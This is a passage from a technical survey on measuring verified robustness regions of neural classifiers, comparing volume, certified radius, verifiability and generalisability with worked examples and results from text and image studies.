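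If two such boxes are verified for the same classifier, both certificates hold, so the classifier is correct throughout their union. A ranking is necessary only for comparing two classifiers, or two certification methods, with different verified regions.

We can rank verified regions by volume. The two boxes in the example have areas of 0.06 and 0.18, so the second ranks higher. If region A lies inside region B, A's volume can't be larger than B's, but the two can be equal. This happens when both are flat boxes, which have zero volume, and it can happen when both are unbounded, because both volumes can be infinite.

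### The same argument for images

Image researchers began to compare certified regions by volume when the regions were no longer always balls. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, originally added equal noise to all coordinates and certified a ball, so methods could be compared by radius. Eiras and colleagues instead use noise with a different spread σᵢ on each coordinate, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid with half-axes r·σᵢ, where r depends on how decisive the vote is. They measure the ellipsoid's size by its "proxy radius", the radius of a ball with the same volume.

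R̃ = r · (σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σₙ)^(1/n).

An ellipsoid's proxy radius is the radius of the ball with the same volume. It serves the same purpose for ellipsoids as half the mean side length does for boxes. For example, an ellipse with half-axes 0.5 and 2 has a proxy radius of 1, because it has the same area as a circle of radius 1. A circle of radius 0.9 ranks below the ellipse by proxy radius, even though the ellipse doesn't contain the circle.

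In one experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average certified radius was 0.729 with equal noise and 0.730 with ANCER, the method that adapts the noise to each image. The average proxy radius rose from 0.729 to 1.513. Comparing only the certified radii would have missed nearly all of ANCER's improvement. An ImageNet picture typically has 150,528 coordinates, so doubling the proxy radius multiplies the volume by a number with more than 45,000 digits, which is why the researchers report the root instead of the volume itself.

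However, Eiras and colleagues maximise the proxy radius in ANCER only on the condition that the ellipsoid still contains the largest ball that equal noise would have certified. Volume then only ranks regions that are all at least as good as that ball, which is much safer than ranking arbitrary regions. Their software solves a relaxed version of this problem, and in their results the condition does not always hold. For one set of networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, the share of images with a correct prediction fell from 88% to 84%, so some images lost their certificate, while the average proxy radius rose from 1.007 to 1.481. Part of the loss may come from ANCER giving no answer, as a precaution, where the certified regions of two images overlap.

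Later work adopted the measure with little further argument. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, call volume "the natural scalar measure" for regions that are not round and cite earlier papers that use it. Their method projects each image onto a few directions and discards the rest, so a change of any size along a discarded direction cannot affect the answer. Every certified region therefore has infinite volume, so the researchers compare only the parts inside the cube of possible images, which the range of pixel values defines.

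Casadio and colleagues reduce sentence vectors from 384 to 30 dimensions before classifying them, so a verified box that is bounded in the 30 dimensions is unbounded in the original 384. Its volume is finite only because they measure it after the reduction.

In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) measure both the certified radius and the full certified region. In their method, the radius equals the smallest scale factor of the noise times the radius for noise that is equal in every direction, so it depends entirely on the narrowest direction.

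### Other measures that agree with inclusion

Step 4 would work equally well with the sum of the side lengths in place of volume, because a box inside another box has the smaller sum, and the sums of any two boxes can be compared. The same is true of the longest diagonal, the shortest half-width and the number of test sentences in the box.

These measures can rank two boxes differently when neither contains the other. The table shows two ways of enlarging a 30-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1.

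| Measure | Original cube | Every side 10% longer | One side ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, relative to the cube | 1 | 17.4 | 10 |
| Shortest half-width | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| Sum of side lengths | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Longest diagonal | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.14 |

The box that grew a little on every side scores higher on volume and shortest half-width, while the box that grew along one axis scores higher on the other two measures. Which certificate is more useful depends on where the embeddings of new sentences fall. If rephrasing a question moves its embedding by 0.3 along the long axis, only the second box still contains it, but if rephrasing moves it by 0.052 along each of several axes, only the first box does.

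Volume is the only measure, up to the choice of unit, that adds up over separate regions and stays the same when a region is moved. Using it therefore assumes that every part of the embedding space matters equally, but sentences gather in some parts and are absent from others. A measure based on probability would give more weight to the parts where sentences gather.

The other, more helpful property is that stretching an axis multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Other rankings, such as by shortest half-width, can reverse. A box of 0.2 by 0.2 has a larger shortest half-width than one of 0.1 by 0.6. If the first coordinate is multiplied by ten, the boxes measure 2 by 0.2 and 1 by 0.6, and the second now has the larger shortest half-width. By area, the second box ranks higher both before and after. This is an advantage for learned embeddings, whose coordinates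 have no natural unit.

### What the radius shows

The main alternative to volume is the certified radius, the largest distance from an input within which a method proves that the class does not change. It is a lower bound on the true distance to the nearest point with a different class. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues call that true distance the maximal safe radius and compute lower and upper bounds on it in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020).

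A text is represented as a sequence of word vectors, and only selected words, often just one, may change. The maximal safe radius is the largest ε such that the network gives the same class to every point within distance ε of the original, with the other words fixed. Finding it exactly is NP-hard and in practice takes too long for networks of realistic size.

The researchers find an upper bound by searching for word substitutions that change the predicted class. Their program builds a tree in which each level replaces one more word. It tries the nearest 1,000 or 10,000 words as replacements and first explores the branches where the network's confidence drops most. A filter removes ungrammatical replacements. In the review "this is art paying homage to art", replacing "art" with "graffiti" changed the prediction from positive to negative. The distance to any text that changes the class is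 an upper bound on the safe radius, because that radius cannot extend past a point of another class.

The lower bound is the largest ε found for which linear relaxation can still prove that the predicted class stays the same. The proof covers every point in the ball of radius ε around the input's embedding, including the many points that correspond to no word.

The two bounds are far apart. For one network classifying IMDB film reviews with 50-dimensional word vectors, the average lower bound was 0.055 and the average upper bound 0.986, both as fractions of the diameter of the embedding space. On the shorter reviews of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a network with GloVe vectors, a standard word embedding, had bounds of 0.007 and 0.646. The lower bound may be too small because the relaxation is loose, and the upper bound may be too large because the search tries only actual words, while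 the nearest misclassified point may lie between them. Where the search found no misclassification, the researchers used the full diameter, which raises the average upper bound further.

Converting radii to volumes makes the uncertainty look worse. Two balls in 50 dimensions with radii of 0.055 and 0.986 differ in volume by a factor of almost 10⁶³. Like a small certified radius, a small certified volume may mean either that the network isn't robust or that the proof is too loose.

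A certified radius applies in every direction, so if a sentence has a radius of 0.05, no change to its embedding smaller than that can alter the classifier's answer. Volume alone gives no such guarantee, because a box with a large volume can still be very narrow along some axes.

The radius measures only the distance from a sentence to the nearest misclassified point. If a single such point is close, the radius is small even when the classifier is correct over long distances in all other directions. Volume includes the space in those directions, but it does not show which directions they are.

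La Malfa and colleagues themselves warn that a single distance cannot capture which changes matter in embeddings such as GloVe, especially in many dimensions. GloVe places words that occur in similar contexts close together, so "good" may have "bad" as a neighbour. The same objection applies to volume, which also reduces a region to one number.

### Counting certified sentences

Verifiability is the percentage of a given set of regions that a verifier proves. It avoids the problem of shape because the regions are fixed in advance. Casadio and colleagues call one network more verifiable than another if it has the higher percentage on the same set. If all the regions are cubes with the same ε, their total verified volume is the number of proved cubes times (2ε)ᵐ, so volume and verifiability give the same ranking.

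Verified volume and verifiability, the share of regions that a verifier can prove, may rank classifiers differently when the regions differ in size. Suppose a verifier tests two classifiers on 100 sentences in a 30-dimensional embedding space. For the first classifier, it proves cubes with sides of 0.1 around 90 of the sentences, which gives a total volume of 9 · 10⁻²⁹. For the second, it proves only one cube, with sides of 0.2 and a volume of about 10⁻²¹. The second classifier has 12 million times the verified volume but a certificate for only one sentence. Verifiability, on the other hand, doesn't measure how large each verified region is, and one can raise it simply by choosing smaller regions.

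Certified accuracy at radius R is usually defined as the share of the test set that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least R. Eiras and colleagues follow this definition and apply it to the proxy radius too, which makes it possible to count the inputs whose region has at least a given volume. Certified accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy at R = 0 and falls as R grows. Misclassified inputs count as failures at every radius, whereas verifiability often concerns regions of only one class.

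Certified accuracy at a single value of R does not show how far regions extend beyond R. The curve across values of R shows this, and also whether a high average volume comes from a few large regions or many moderate ones.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

If a network's weights are all zero and its bias favors the positive class, it predicts the positive class for every input. A verifier will then prove that this prediction holds throughout any region, however large, so the verified volume has no limit. On the robot dataset, this classifier gets only half of the sentences right.

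Restricting the measurement to a bounded part of the space does not remove the constant classifier's advantage. In the experiments by Casadio and colleagues, the smallest box that encloses all the training sentences of the robot dataset has a volume of 6.14 · 10⁻⁵, and the constant classifier can be verified throughout that box. Their boxes around sentences and word-level variants have a total volume of 3.7 · 10⁻²⁷. Even if a verifier proved a good classifier robust on all of those boxes, the constant one would have about 10²² times the verified volume.

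Verifiability would not detect a constant classifier either if all the regions belonged to the positive class. Casadio and colleagues draw their regions around positive sentences because the negative class covers "all other sentences" and has no common meaning. They guard against useless classifiers by requiring sufficient accuracy. Their baseline network classifies 93.57% of the test sentences correctly on the robot dataset and 94.49% on the medical one. Certified accuracy over both classes would also detect a constant classifier, whose score could not exceed 50% on the full robot dataset.

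*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding example for the radius. With smoothing, the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the spread of the noise, p is the probability that the network gives the winning class on a noisy copy of the input, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a constant classifier, p equals 1 and the true radius is infinite. In practice, one estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies, so the certified radius is finite. The paper compares the constant classifier with one that has p = 0.9 for the correct class on every input, using two equally large classes, σ = 1, and a radius of 0 for misclassified inputs.

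| Noisy copies per input | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher, although it misclassifies half of the inputs and the other classifier misclassifies none after the majority vote.

Sun and colleagues argue that the average radius gives too much weight to easy inputs, and that this has also affected research on real classifiers. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0, the same gain as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. They found that training methods with a high average radius did worse on hard images than plain training with noise. They achieved the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on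 easy ones. They recommend reporting the distribution of p over all inputs instead of an average radius.

In 30 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius from 2.3 to 3.0 makes its volume about 2,900 times larger. An average volume is even more exposed to this effect because a few large regions can dominate it.

An accuracy requirement rules out the constant classifier but not a mild bias toward the positive class. Adding 0.5 to the score 2x₁ − x₂ raises the limit on ε for a verifiable cube around (0.4, 0.1) from 0.233 to 0.4, which nearly triples the cube's area. It also changes the score of a negative sentence at (0.1, 0.4) from −0.2 to 0.3, so the classifier now mislabels it. A developer who looks only at the volume around positive sentences will see an improvement and miss this error.

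### A large region without a sentence

A large verified region can be useless even if the classifier is accurate. Casadio and colleagues point out that a verifier could succeed on every region in a set even though none of them contains a sentence outside the dataset.

There are infinitely many possible sentences, but they can be arranged in a list, for instance by length and then alphabetically. Any set of points that can be listed has zero volume, so removing every embedded sentence from a region would leave its volume unchanged. A flat box also has zero volume, even if it contains a thousand embedded sentences asking whether one is talking to a robot.

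Volume can measure the strength of a text certificate only indirectly, to the extent that larger regions also contain more of the sentences users write. Whether they do depends on the direction in which the region grows. If the embedding space has 30 axes and the variants of a question differ along 20 of them, doubling the width of the verified box along the other ten multiplies its volume by 1,024 without adding any variants.

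## Finding the largest region that can be verified

In most of the work described so far, researchers choose a region and then try to verify it. One can instead search for the largest region around a sentence that a verifier can verify. The region's size then depends on the classifier and the verifier rather than on a chosen ε, but it still depends on which shapes the search allows. Maximising volume alone also favours extending the region in directions that the classifier ignores, whether or not sentences vary along them.

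### Binary search on ε

The simplest search looks for the largest ε-cube, so the only number to find is ε. Binary search keeps two values of ε, a smaller one at which the verifier has succeeded and a larger one at which it has failed. It tests the value halfway between them and replaces one of the two according to the result. Each test halves the gap, so ten tests narrow an initial gap of 1 to about 0.001.

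For the linear score 2x₁ − x₂ and a sentence at (0.4, 0.1), the true limit is 0.7/3, or about 0.233. Verification fails at 0.5 and 0.25, succeeds at 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.21875, fails at 0.234, and so on.

A classifier that is correct throughout one cube is also correct throughout every smaller cube with the same centre, so the search has a single threshold to find. A complete verifier with unlimited time would find it. In practice the search has to treat a timeout as a failure, so a faster computer may return a larger ε for the same classifier.

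An incomplete verifier may prove a large region and then fail on a smaller one inside it. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) explains how this happens. For an unstable ReLU with input t, some verifiers use the line 0 as the lower bound if the negative part of the input range is longer than the positive part, and the line t otherwise. Take the score ReLU(t) + 0.5, where earlier layers compute t. If t ranges from −1 to 0.9 over the large region, the lower line is 0, and the lower bound on the score is 0.5. If t ranges from −0.8 to 0.9 over the smaller region, the lower line is t, and the bound drops to −0.3, so the proof fails even though the score is never below 0.5.

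A binary search that runs into such a failure discards all larger values of ε, including some that the verifier could have proved. The ε it returns is still valid, but it may not be the largest provable one. Kern and colleagues, whose verifier splits regions into smaller ones, solve the problem by keeping the old bounds wherever they are tighter than the new ones, since a bound that holds on a region also holds on every part of it. This helps a binary search only if the verifier has already tried the larger cube.

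### The largest box around a point, for a linear classifier

A box has m half-widths to choose instead of one, and for a linear score we can work out the best choice exactly. Let g be the score at the centre of the box, aⱼ the size |wⱼ| of the weight on axis j, and rⱼ the half-width along that axis. The lowest score in the box is g minus the sum of all aⱼrⱼ, so the box is safe as long as

a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₘrₘ ≤ g.

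(With equality, the score is exactly zero at one corner, so a strict certificate needs a very slightly smaller box.)

The product aⱼrⱼ is the part of the margin g that axis j uses up. We can write the volume in terms of these parts:

V = 2ᵐ · r₁r₂…rₘ = 2ᵐ · (a₁r₁)(a₂r₂)…(aₘrₘ) / (a₁a₂…aₘ).

The search has no influence on the denominator, which contains only the classifier's weights. The numerator is a product of m numbers whose sum is at most g, and such a product is largest when the numbers are equal. The largest box therefore uses the same amount of margin, g/m, on every axis, which gives

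rⱼ = g / (m · aⱼ).

A cube has to have the same half-width everywhere, so the best it can do is ε = g / (a₁ + … + aₘ). Dividing the two volumes gives

largest box / best cube = (arithmetic mean of the aⱼ / geometric mean of the aⱼ)ᵐ.

The ratio is 1 if all weights have the same size and greater than 1 otherwise. With weights of 3 and 1 and g = 1.2, the largest box has half-widths of 1.2/(2 · 3) = 0.2 and 1.2/(2 · 1) = 0.6, and its area is 0.4 · 1.2 = 0.48. The largest cube has ε = 1.2/4 = 0.3 and an area of 0.36, so the box is a third larger.

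In 30 dimensions the same imbalance matters far more. If half of the 30 weights are 3 and half are 1, the arithmetic mean is 2 and the geometric mean is √3, so the ratio of the box's volume to the cube's is (2/√3)³⁰, or about 75. The box is twice as wide as the cube along the 15 axes with small weights and a third narrower along the other 15.

So the search gains volume by widening the box in directions that hardly affect the classifier and narrowing it in directions that affect it more. The narrowing can exclude sentences that the cube contains. In the two-dimensional example, a rephrasing that moves the embedding by 0.25 along the first axis is inside the cube but outside the larger box.

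The box does not contain the cube either. The largest verifiable cube already uses the whole margin, so widening it along any axis with a non-zero weight invalidates the certificate. A verified box with the same centre can be wider than the cube along one of these axes only if it is narrower along another.

If a weight is zero, the half-width on that axis has no limit and the volume is infinite. The usual remedy is to search only within a bounded domain, but then the domain partly determines the result. If no coordinate in the example may move by more than 0.5, the second half-width shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5, which leaves more margin for the first, and the area becomes 0.467. On an axis with zero weight, the box fills the domain, so doubling the domain's width on that axis doubles the volume even though the classifier hasn't changed.

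If the box can be off-centre, the volume is infinite for every linear classifier, because each side can extend without limit in the direction that raises the score.

### Letting the sides vary in a neural network

As long as no ReLU switches state, a network computes a linear score and the formula above applies. Finding larger boxes requires a search. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, treat the half-widths as variables and maximise the sum of their logarithms, which is equivalent to maximising volume. They require the lower bound on the output for the correct class to exceed the upper bounds on all the others. They compute these bounds with both linear relaxation and interval arithmetic, and keep the tighter result at each neuron.

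With many variables, a binary search no longer works, so the program follows the gradient of the bounds with respect to the half-widths. It adds a penalty for violating the constraint and raises the penalty as it goes. If the final box still violates the constraint, the program shrinks all sides by 1% at a time until the proof succeeds. The resulting box is verified but not necessarily the largest possible, because the bounds are loose and gradient methods can get stuck in local optima.

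The researchers tested this on artificial points in the plane and on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN). They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to cause mistakes. The table gives average half-widths for pixel values between −1 and 1. For the boxes, this is the geometric mean over all pixels, which can be compared directly with the ε of a cube.

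| Images and training | Accuracy | Cube | Box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.9% | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 90.4% | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 88.4% | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 84.3% | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 78.2% | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

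The MNIST rows are for networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. These ratios are per axis. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even a ratio of 1.13 means a volume about 10⁴² times as large. In 30 dimensions, the same ratio would mean a volume about 40 times as large.

Adversarial training enlarged the boxes much more than the cubes. On MNIST, the cube's half-width grew by a factor of 1.6 and the box's mean half-width by a factor of 4. Liu and colleagues explain that their adversarially trained networks rely on fewer pixels, so the boxes can extend further along the others, reaching a half-width of 0.4 for some pixels. Small weights have the same effect in the linear case. This is desirable if the ignored pixels are background, but the volume alone is not enough to establish this. On SVHN, the network with the larger boxes also misclassified more images.

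The shape of the boxes depended mainly on the network. Liu and colleagues compared the lists of half-widths for all pairs of MNIST test images by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional. The average was 0.977 for an ordinary network and 0.996 for an adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.75 for random lists. For a linear classifier the similarity is exactly 1, because rⱼ is proportional to 1/aⱼ for every input. This makes the boxes useful for studying a classifier. For example, with a network that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, they were narrower around the horizontal stroke that only the 7 has. For text, the similarity in shape is a drawback, because different questions vary in different ways, but the largest boxes around them would all have nearly the same shape.

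Liu and colleagues also suggest tilted boxes as a next step. With a linear classifier, tilting would again make the volume infinite, because the box could be turned until one axis is parallel to the weight vector, and the score would then not depend on the other axes. In the example with weights 3 and 1, the box would have a half-width of 1.2/√10, or about 0.38, along that axis and no limit along the other. Giving a search more freedom to choose the shape makes its result depend more on where the domain ends.

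### Starting from a cube or ball

ANCER requires the final region to contain the best ball, which keeps the search from giving up width in sensitive directions. Eiras and colleagues' program starts from the best noise level shared by all coordinates, then adjusts each coordinate's noise separately in 100 steps. At each step, it estimates the result of the vote from 100 noisy copies of the image.

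With a linear classifier, this requirement would rule out any gain except on axes with zero weight, as the calculation above shows for boxes. The networks in the experiments are not linear, and changing the noise also changes the smoothed classifier, so gains are possible. For one set of CIFAR-10 networks, searching for volume raised the average radius of the largest ball inside the certified ellipsoid from 1.117 to 1.449, so the guarantee improved even in the narrowest direction. The average proxy radius rose to 1.772. Certifying an ImageNet picture took slightly longer, at 147 seconds on average compared with 136 for the best equal noise.

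Zheng also begins with a cube, but enlarges it one side at a time. A binary search finds the largest cube around the input. The program then pushes the lower and upper bounds of each coordinate outwards until none can move further. No side of the resulting "robustness hyperrectangle" can grow on its own, but another box may have a larger volume.

Zheng tests each box by sampling, so the method works even for classifiers whose inner workings are unknown. In one example, the program checks about 18,000 random points. If the classifier gives the same answer at 99% or more of them, one can be 95% confident that it does so in at least 98% of the box. This is a statistical statement about volume, not a proof, so the box is not a verified region and can still contain a small misclassified part.

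In an example from medical data, two classifiers predict the risk of stroke for a 79-year-old patient. Only age and body mass index may vary, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For logistic regression, a linear method, the box runs from 0.63 to 1 in age and from 0 to 1 in body mass index. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the box runs from 0.50 to 1 in age and from 0 to 0.62 in body mass index.

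The first box has an area of 0.37 and the second 0.31, so logistic regression ranks higher by area even though its prediction is stable over a smaller range of ages. Its box is larger because body mass index cannot change its prediction for this patient. In both boxes, the age range ends at 1 only because the scale ends there.

### Moving the centre and combining regions

A ball centred on an input near the edge of its class has to be small, even if there is plenty of room on the other side. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the centre move. It first looks for the misclassified point nearest to the centre. The distance to that point is the radius of the largest safe ball, so no binary search is needed. *LEVIS* formulates this search as a mixed-integer problem, with one yes-or-no variable for the state of each ReLU. Standard optimisation software can solve the problem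 exactly.

Because the exact method is slow, the researchers also use a faster version that needs yes-or-no variables for only a few of the neurons. On networks with 894 neurons, it reduced the time per image from 10.5 to 1.3 seconds for MNIST and from 17.5 to 6.0 seconds for CIFAR-10, and its results differed from the exact optimum by at most 0.004. Even a small difference can invalidate a certificate, because if the program returns a point slightly further away than the nearest misclassified one, the ball is too large and contains a misclassified point. A sound verifier could check the final ball to rule this out.

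The first of their two searches, LEVIS-α, finds pairs of misclassified points on opposite sides of the centre, moves the centre to their average, and repeats this until the radius converges. If the region of correct answers is bounded, the final ball touches its boundary in at least two places. Chehade and colleagues tried LEVIS-α on a network that calculates power flows in a small electricity grid from three inputs. Its radii were 3 to 9 times as large as those from two baselines, one of which found the exact largest ball around the original input. In three dimensions, that is 27 to 729 times the volume.

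However, the theorem does not guarantee that the final ball still contains the original input. The largest circle inside a triangle, for example, leaves out all three corners. For a text classifier, the search could verify a large region of the embedding space that is some distance from the sentence it started with.

LEVIS-β, the second search, collects many balls instead of one. It picks a new centre just inside the surface of the last ball, computes the largest safe ball there, and adds it to the collection. Most of the balls are small, and the small ones lie mainly near the boundary of the safe region. On MNIST, most radii were below 0.07.

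At its limit, this approach would cover the class's entire preimage, the set of all points in a bounded domain to which the classifier assigns that class. No correct certificate for the class can cover more. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing the preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Practical methods therefore aim to cover a share of the preimage's volume that the user chooses in advance, called the coverage ratio.

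*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) shows how linear relaxation can help find the largest verifiable region even when the proof for a whole box fails. The relaxation gives a linear expression that is never greater than the score, so the score is positive wherever the expression is positive. If the expression is negative in one corner of a box, the verifier cannot certify the whole box, but it can certify the part on the positive side of a straight cut. A second linear expression, never smaller than the score, gives an outer limit for the preimage.

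*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) builds the covering from non-overlapping pieces, such as boxes. The exact volume of the preimage is unknown, so the target is a share of its estimated volume, and the method reaches that target only with a chosen probability.

Covering a preimage with boxes quickly becomes difficult as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the classifier's boundary cuts off one corner of the domain, so that the preimage is a right-angled triangle in two dimensions and its equivalent in higher ones. The largest single box that fits inside covers half of the triangle, but in m dimensions it covers only m!/mᵐ of the preimage, which is about 10⁻¹² for m = 30.

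A high coverage ratio means that the proofs cover most of the region the classifier assigns to the class, whether or not those assignments are correct. For example, the constant classifier, which assigns every input to the same class, reaches 100% coverage with a single box.

### A search that starts from real sentences

La Malfa and colleagues applied the largest-ε search to text, using the word vectors of film reviews. The experiments with more flexible regions did not use text. Liu and colleagues and Eiras and colleagues tested their searches on images, Chehade and colleagues on images and a power grid, and Zheng on patient records, bank customer data and reduced images of digits.

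Anyone who adapts these methods to sentence embeddings can link the search to language by fixing the shape of the box in advance. If sⱼ is how far the variants of a sentence typically spread along axis j, the box can have half-widths t · sⱼ, and a binary search finds the largest t that the verifier can prove. For a linear classifier the limit is

t = g / (a₁s₁ + … + aₘsₘ).

With weights of 3 and 1, g = 1.2 and spreads of 0.25 and 0.05, t is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, so the half-widths are 0.375 and 0.075. This box has an area of 0.1125, less than a quarter of the largest box's 0.48, but it covers variants up to 1.5 times as far out as the typical ones. The largest box has a half-width of 0.2 on the first axis, which is less than the typical spread of 0.25.

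## What experiments show about volume, provability and unseen sentences

Few searches for the largest verifiable region have dealt with whole sentences. The most detailed measurements on sentence embeddings come from an experiment by Casadio and colleagues, who chose several sets of regions in advance, tried to verify each region and counted how many altered sentences fell inside. The sets' average region volumes range from about 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁹. Two sets have nearly the same average volume but different shapes, so comparing them can help show whether volume or shape matters more.

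### Two percentages

The classifier has 30 inputs for the reduced Sentence-BERT vectors, a hidden layer of 128 neurons and two outputs. The researchers trained it without any step to make it robust and repeated the training five times. Test accuracy hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation below 0.3 percentage points. Most of the results below come from ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

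Verifiability is the number of regions that the verifier proves, divided by the number of regions. Generalisability needs a finite set V of embedded sentence variants:

generalisability = number of points of V that lie in at least one region / number of points in V.

Generalisability, like verifiability, is usually given as a percentage, but it depends on neither the classifier nor the verifier. Suppose the verifier proves one of four boxes, and six of ten variants lie in some box but only one lies in the proved box. Verifiability is then 25% and generalisability 60%, although the proof covers only 10% of the variants.

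Casadio and colleagues introduced generalisability as a rough guide to how many unseen sentences of similar meaning a set of regions contains. To obtain V, they applied each of several changes four times, at random places, to the positive training sentences. They used five character-level and six word-level changes for the robot dataset, and added rephrasing by Polyjuice for the medical dataset. This gave 144,500 robot variants and 11,209 medical ones.

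### The baseline results

The table gives average volumes and both percentages for ERAN, as Casadio and colleagues report them. The semantic boxes enclose word-level variants in the robot dataset and Polyjuice variants in the medical one. A dash means there is no published figure.

| Regions | Robot: volume | Verifiability | Generalisability | Medical: volume | Verifiability | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
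| One shrunk box | 7.55 · 10⁻¹¹ | 0% | 50.91% | 2.60 · 10⁻⁹ | 0% | 37.13% |
| 50 clusters | 1.02 · 10⁻¹⁶ | 0% | – | 6.56 · 10⁻¹⁵ | 0% | – |
| 100 clusters | 6.23 · 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.33% | – | 3.25 · 10⁻¹⁷ | 0% | – |
| 200 clusters | 3.31 · 10⁻²⁰ | 0.52% | – | 4.67 · 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.10% | – |
| 250 clusters | 6.42 · 10⁻²² | 0.41% | – | 2.42 · 10⁻²⁰ | 4.08% | – |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0% | 38.47% | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.00% | 28.49% |
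| Semantic boxes | 1.28 · 10⁻³⁰ | 1.80% | 47.67% | 2.01 · 10⁻²⁸ | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.67% | 1.95% | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.86% | 0.09% |

On the robot dataset, ERAN verifies most of the cubes with ε = 0.005, but they contain hardly any variants. The cubes with ε = 0.05 contain more than a third of the variants, but ERAN cannot verify any of these cubes. The medical dataset has the same pattern. Its 989 small cubes contain only ten of the 11,209 variants.

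Casadio and colleagues call this the verifiability-generalisability trade-off. If the centres stay the same, increasing ε produces cubes that contain the smaller ones, so generalisability cannot fall and the share of cubes with a valid certificate cannot rise. The experiment shows how steep the trade-off is for this network and this verifier. However, the two values of ε are a factor of ten apart, and there are no published figures for the values between them, such as 0.01 or 0.02, which a developer would want to know about.

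The small cubes contain 2,821 variants in the robot dataset, or nearly one per cube, but only about one per hundred cubes in the medical dataset. One possible reason is that many of the robot questions come from a template grammar, so deleting a word from one can produce another that is already in the dataset and has its own cube.

When regions differ in shape as well as size, volume predicts coverage poorly. The shrunk box has 6 · 10¹⁹ times the average volume of a word-level box, but its generalisability is only 3.2 percentage points higher than the set of word-level boxes achieves together. Nearly half of the variants lie outside the shrunk box, although it was meant to be the largest region around the positive class. Shrinking a box can exclude positive sentences along with negative ones.

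The clusters seem to contradict the trade-off, because their verifiability on the robot dataset falls from 1.33% to 0.41% as the boxes get smaller. These percentages fit one proved box out of 75 (1.33%), 192 (0.52%) and 244 (0.41%). The researchers list 100, 200 and 250 boxes, but those totals could not produce these percentages in one run or as an average of five, so ERAN probably received fewer boxes. If so, the percentage falls only because the total number of boxes grows while the number proved stays at one.

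Two numbers in the paper's text differ from its tables, in both the preprint and the journal version. The text lists up to 99.60% verifiability for the cubes with ε = 0.005, but that value belongs to a network trained for robustness. It also lists up to 48% generalisability for the cubes with ε = 0.05, while the table has 38.47%. The 48% may be the rounded figure for the word-level boxes.

### Equal average volume, different shapes

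The word-level boxes and the cubes with ε = 0.05 are the closest match in volume, at 1.28 · 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³⁰ respectively. Their mean side lengths, 0.1008 and 0.1000, differ by less than 1%. Yet the word-level boxes have higher verifiability, at 1.80% against 0% with ERAN and 11.69% against 1.79% with the complete verifier Marabou. They also have higher generalisability, at 47.67% against 38.47%. Casadio and colleagues conclude that a region's precision, meaning how closely its shape follows the sentences, matters as well as its volume.

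This inference assumes that the cubes and the word-level boxes are similar in size, but only their average volumes are similar. Every cube has a volume of 10⁻³⁰, while the word-level boxes vary from sentence to sentence. In 30 dimensions, moderate variation in width can make the average volume much larger than the typical one. Suppose all sides of a box scale together and the natural logarithm of this scale is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that boxes commonly differ in width by about 20%. The natural logarithm of the volume then has a standard deviation of 30 · 0.2 = 6, and the average volume is e^(6²/2) = e¹⁸, or about 66 million, times the median. With an average volume of 1.28 · 10⁻³⁰, the median box would have a mean side length of only 0.055.

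If the real boxes vary like this, most are much smaller than the cubes, and a verifier will prove some of them just because they are small. ERAN's 1.80% is only 50 or 60 boxes, which could be the smallest ones, perhaps from sentences that the word-level changes barely affected.

The other semantic boxes show the same pattern. The researchers also built boxes that each used a single kind of character-level change, and the table gives the average volume of these boxes and their verifiability with ERAN.

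| Variants in the box | Robot: volume | Verifiability | Medical: volume | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters repeated | 1.56 · 10⁻³¹ | 1.66% | 1.06 · 10⁻³² | 48.71% |
| Letters swapped | 1.57 · 10⁻³¹ | 2.07% | 3.42 · 10⁻³¹ | 42.60% |
| Letters inserted | 3.21 · 10⁻³¹ | 2.63% | 9.11 · 10⁻³³ | 44.66% |
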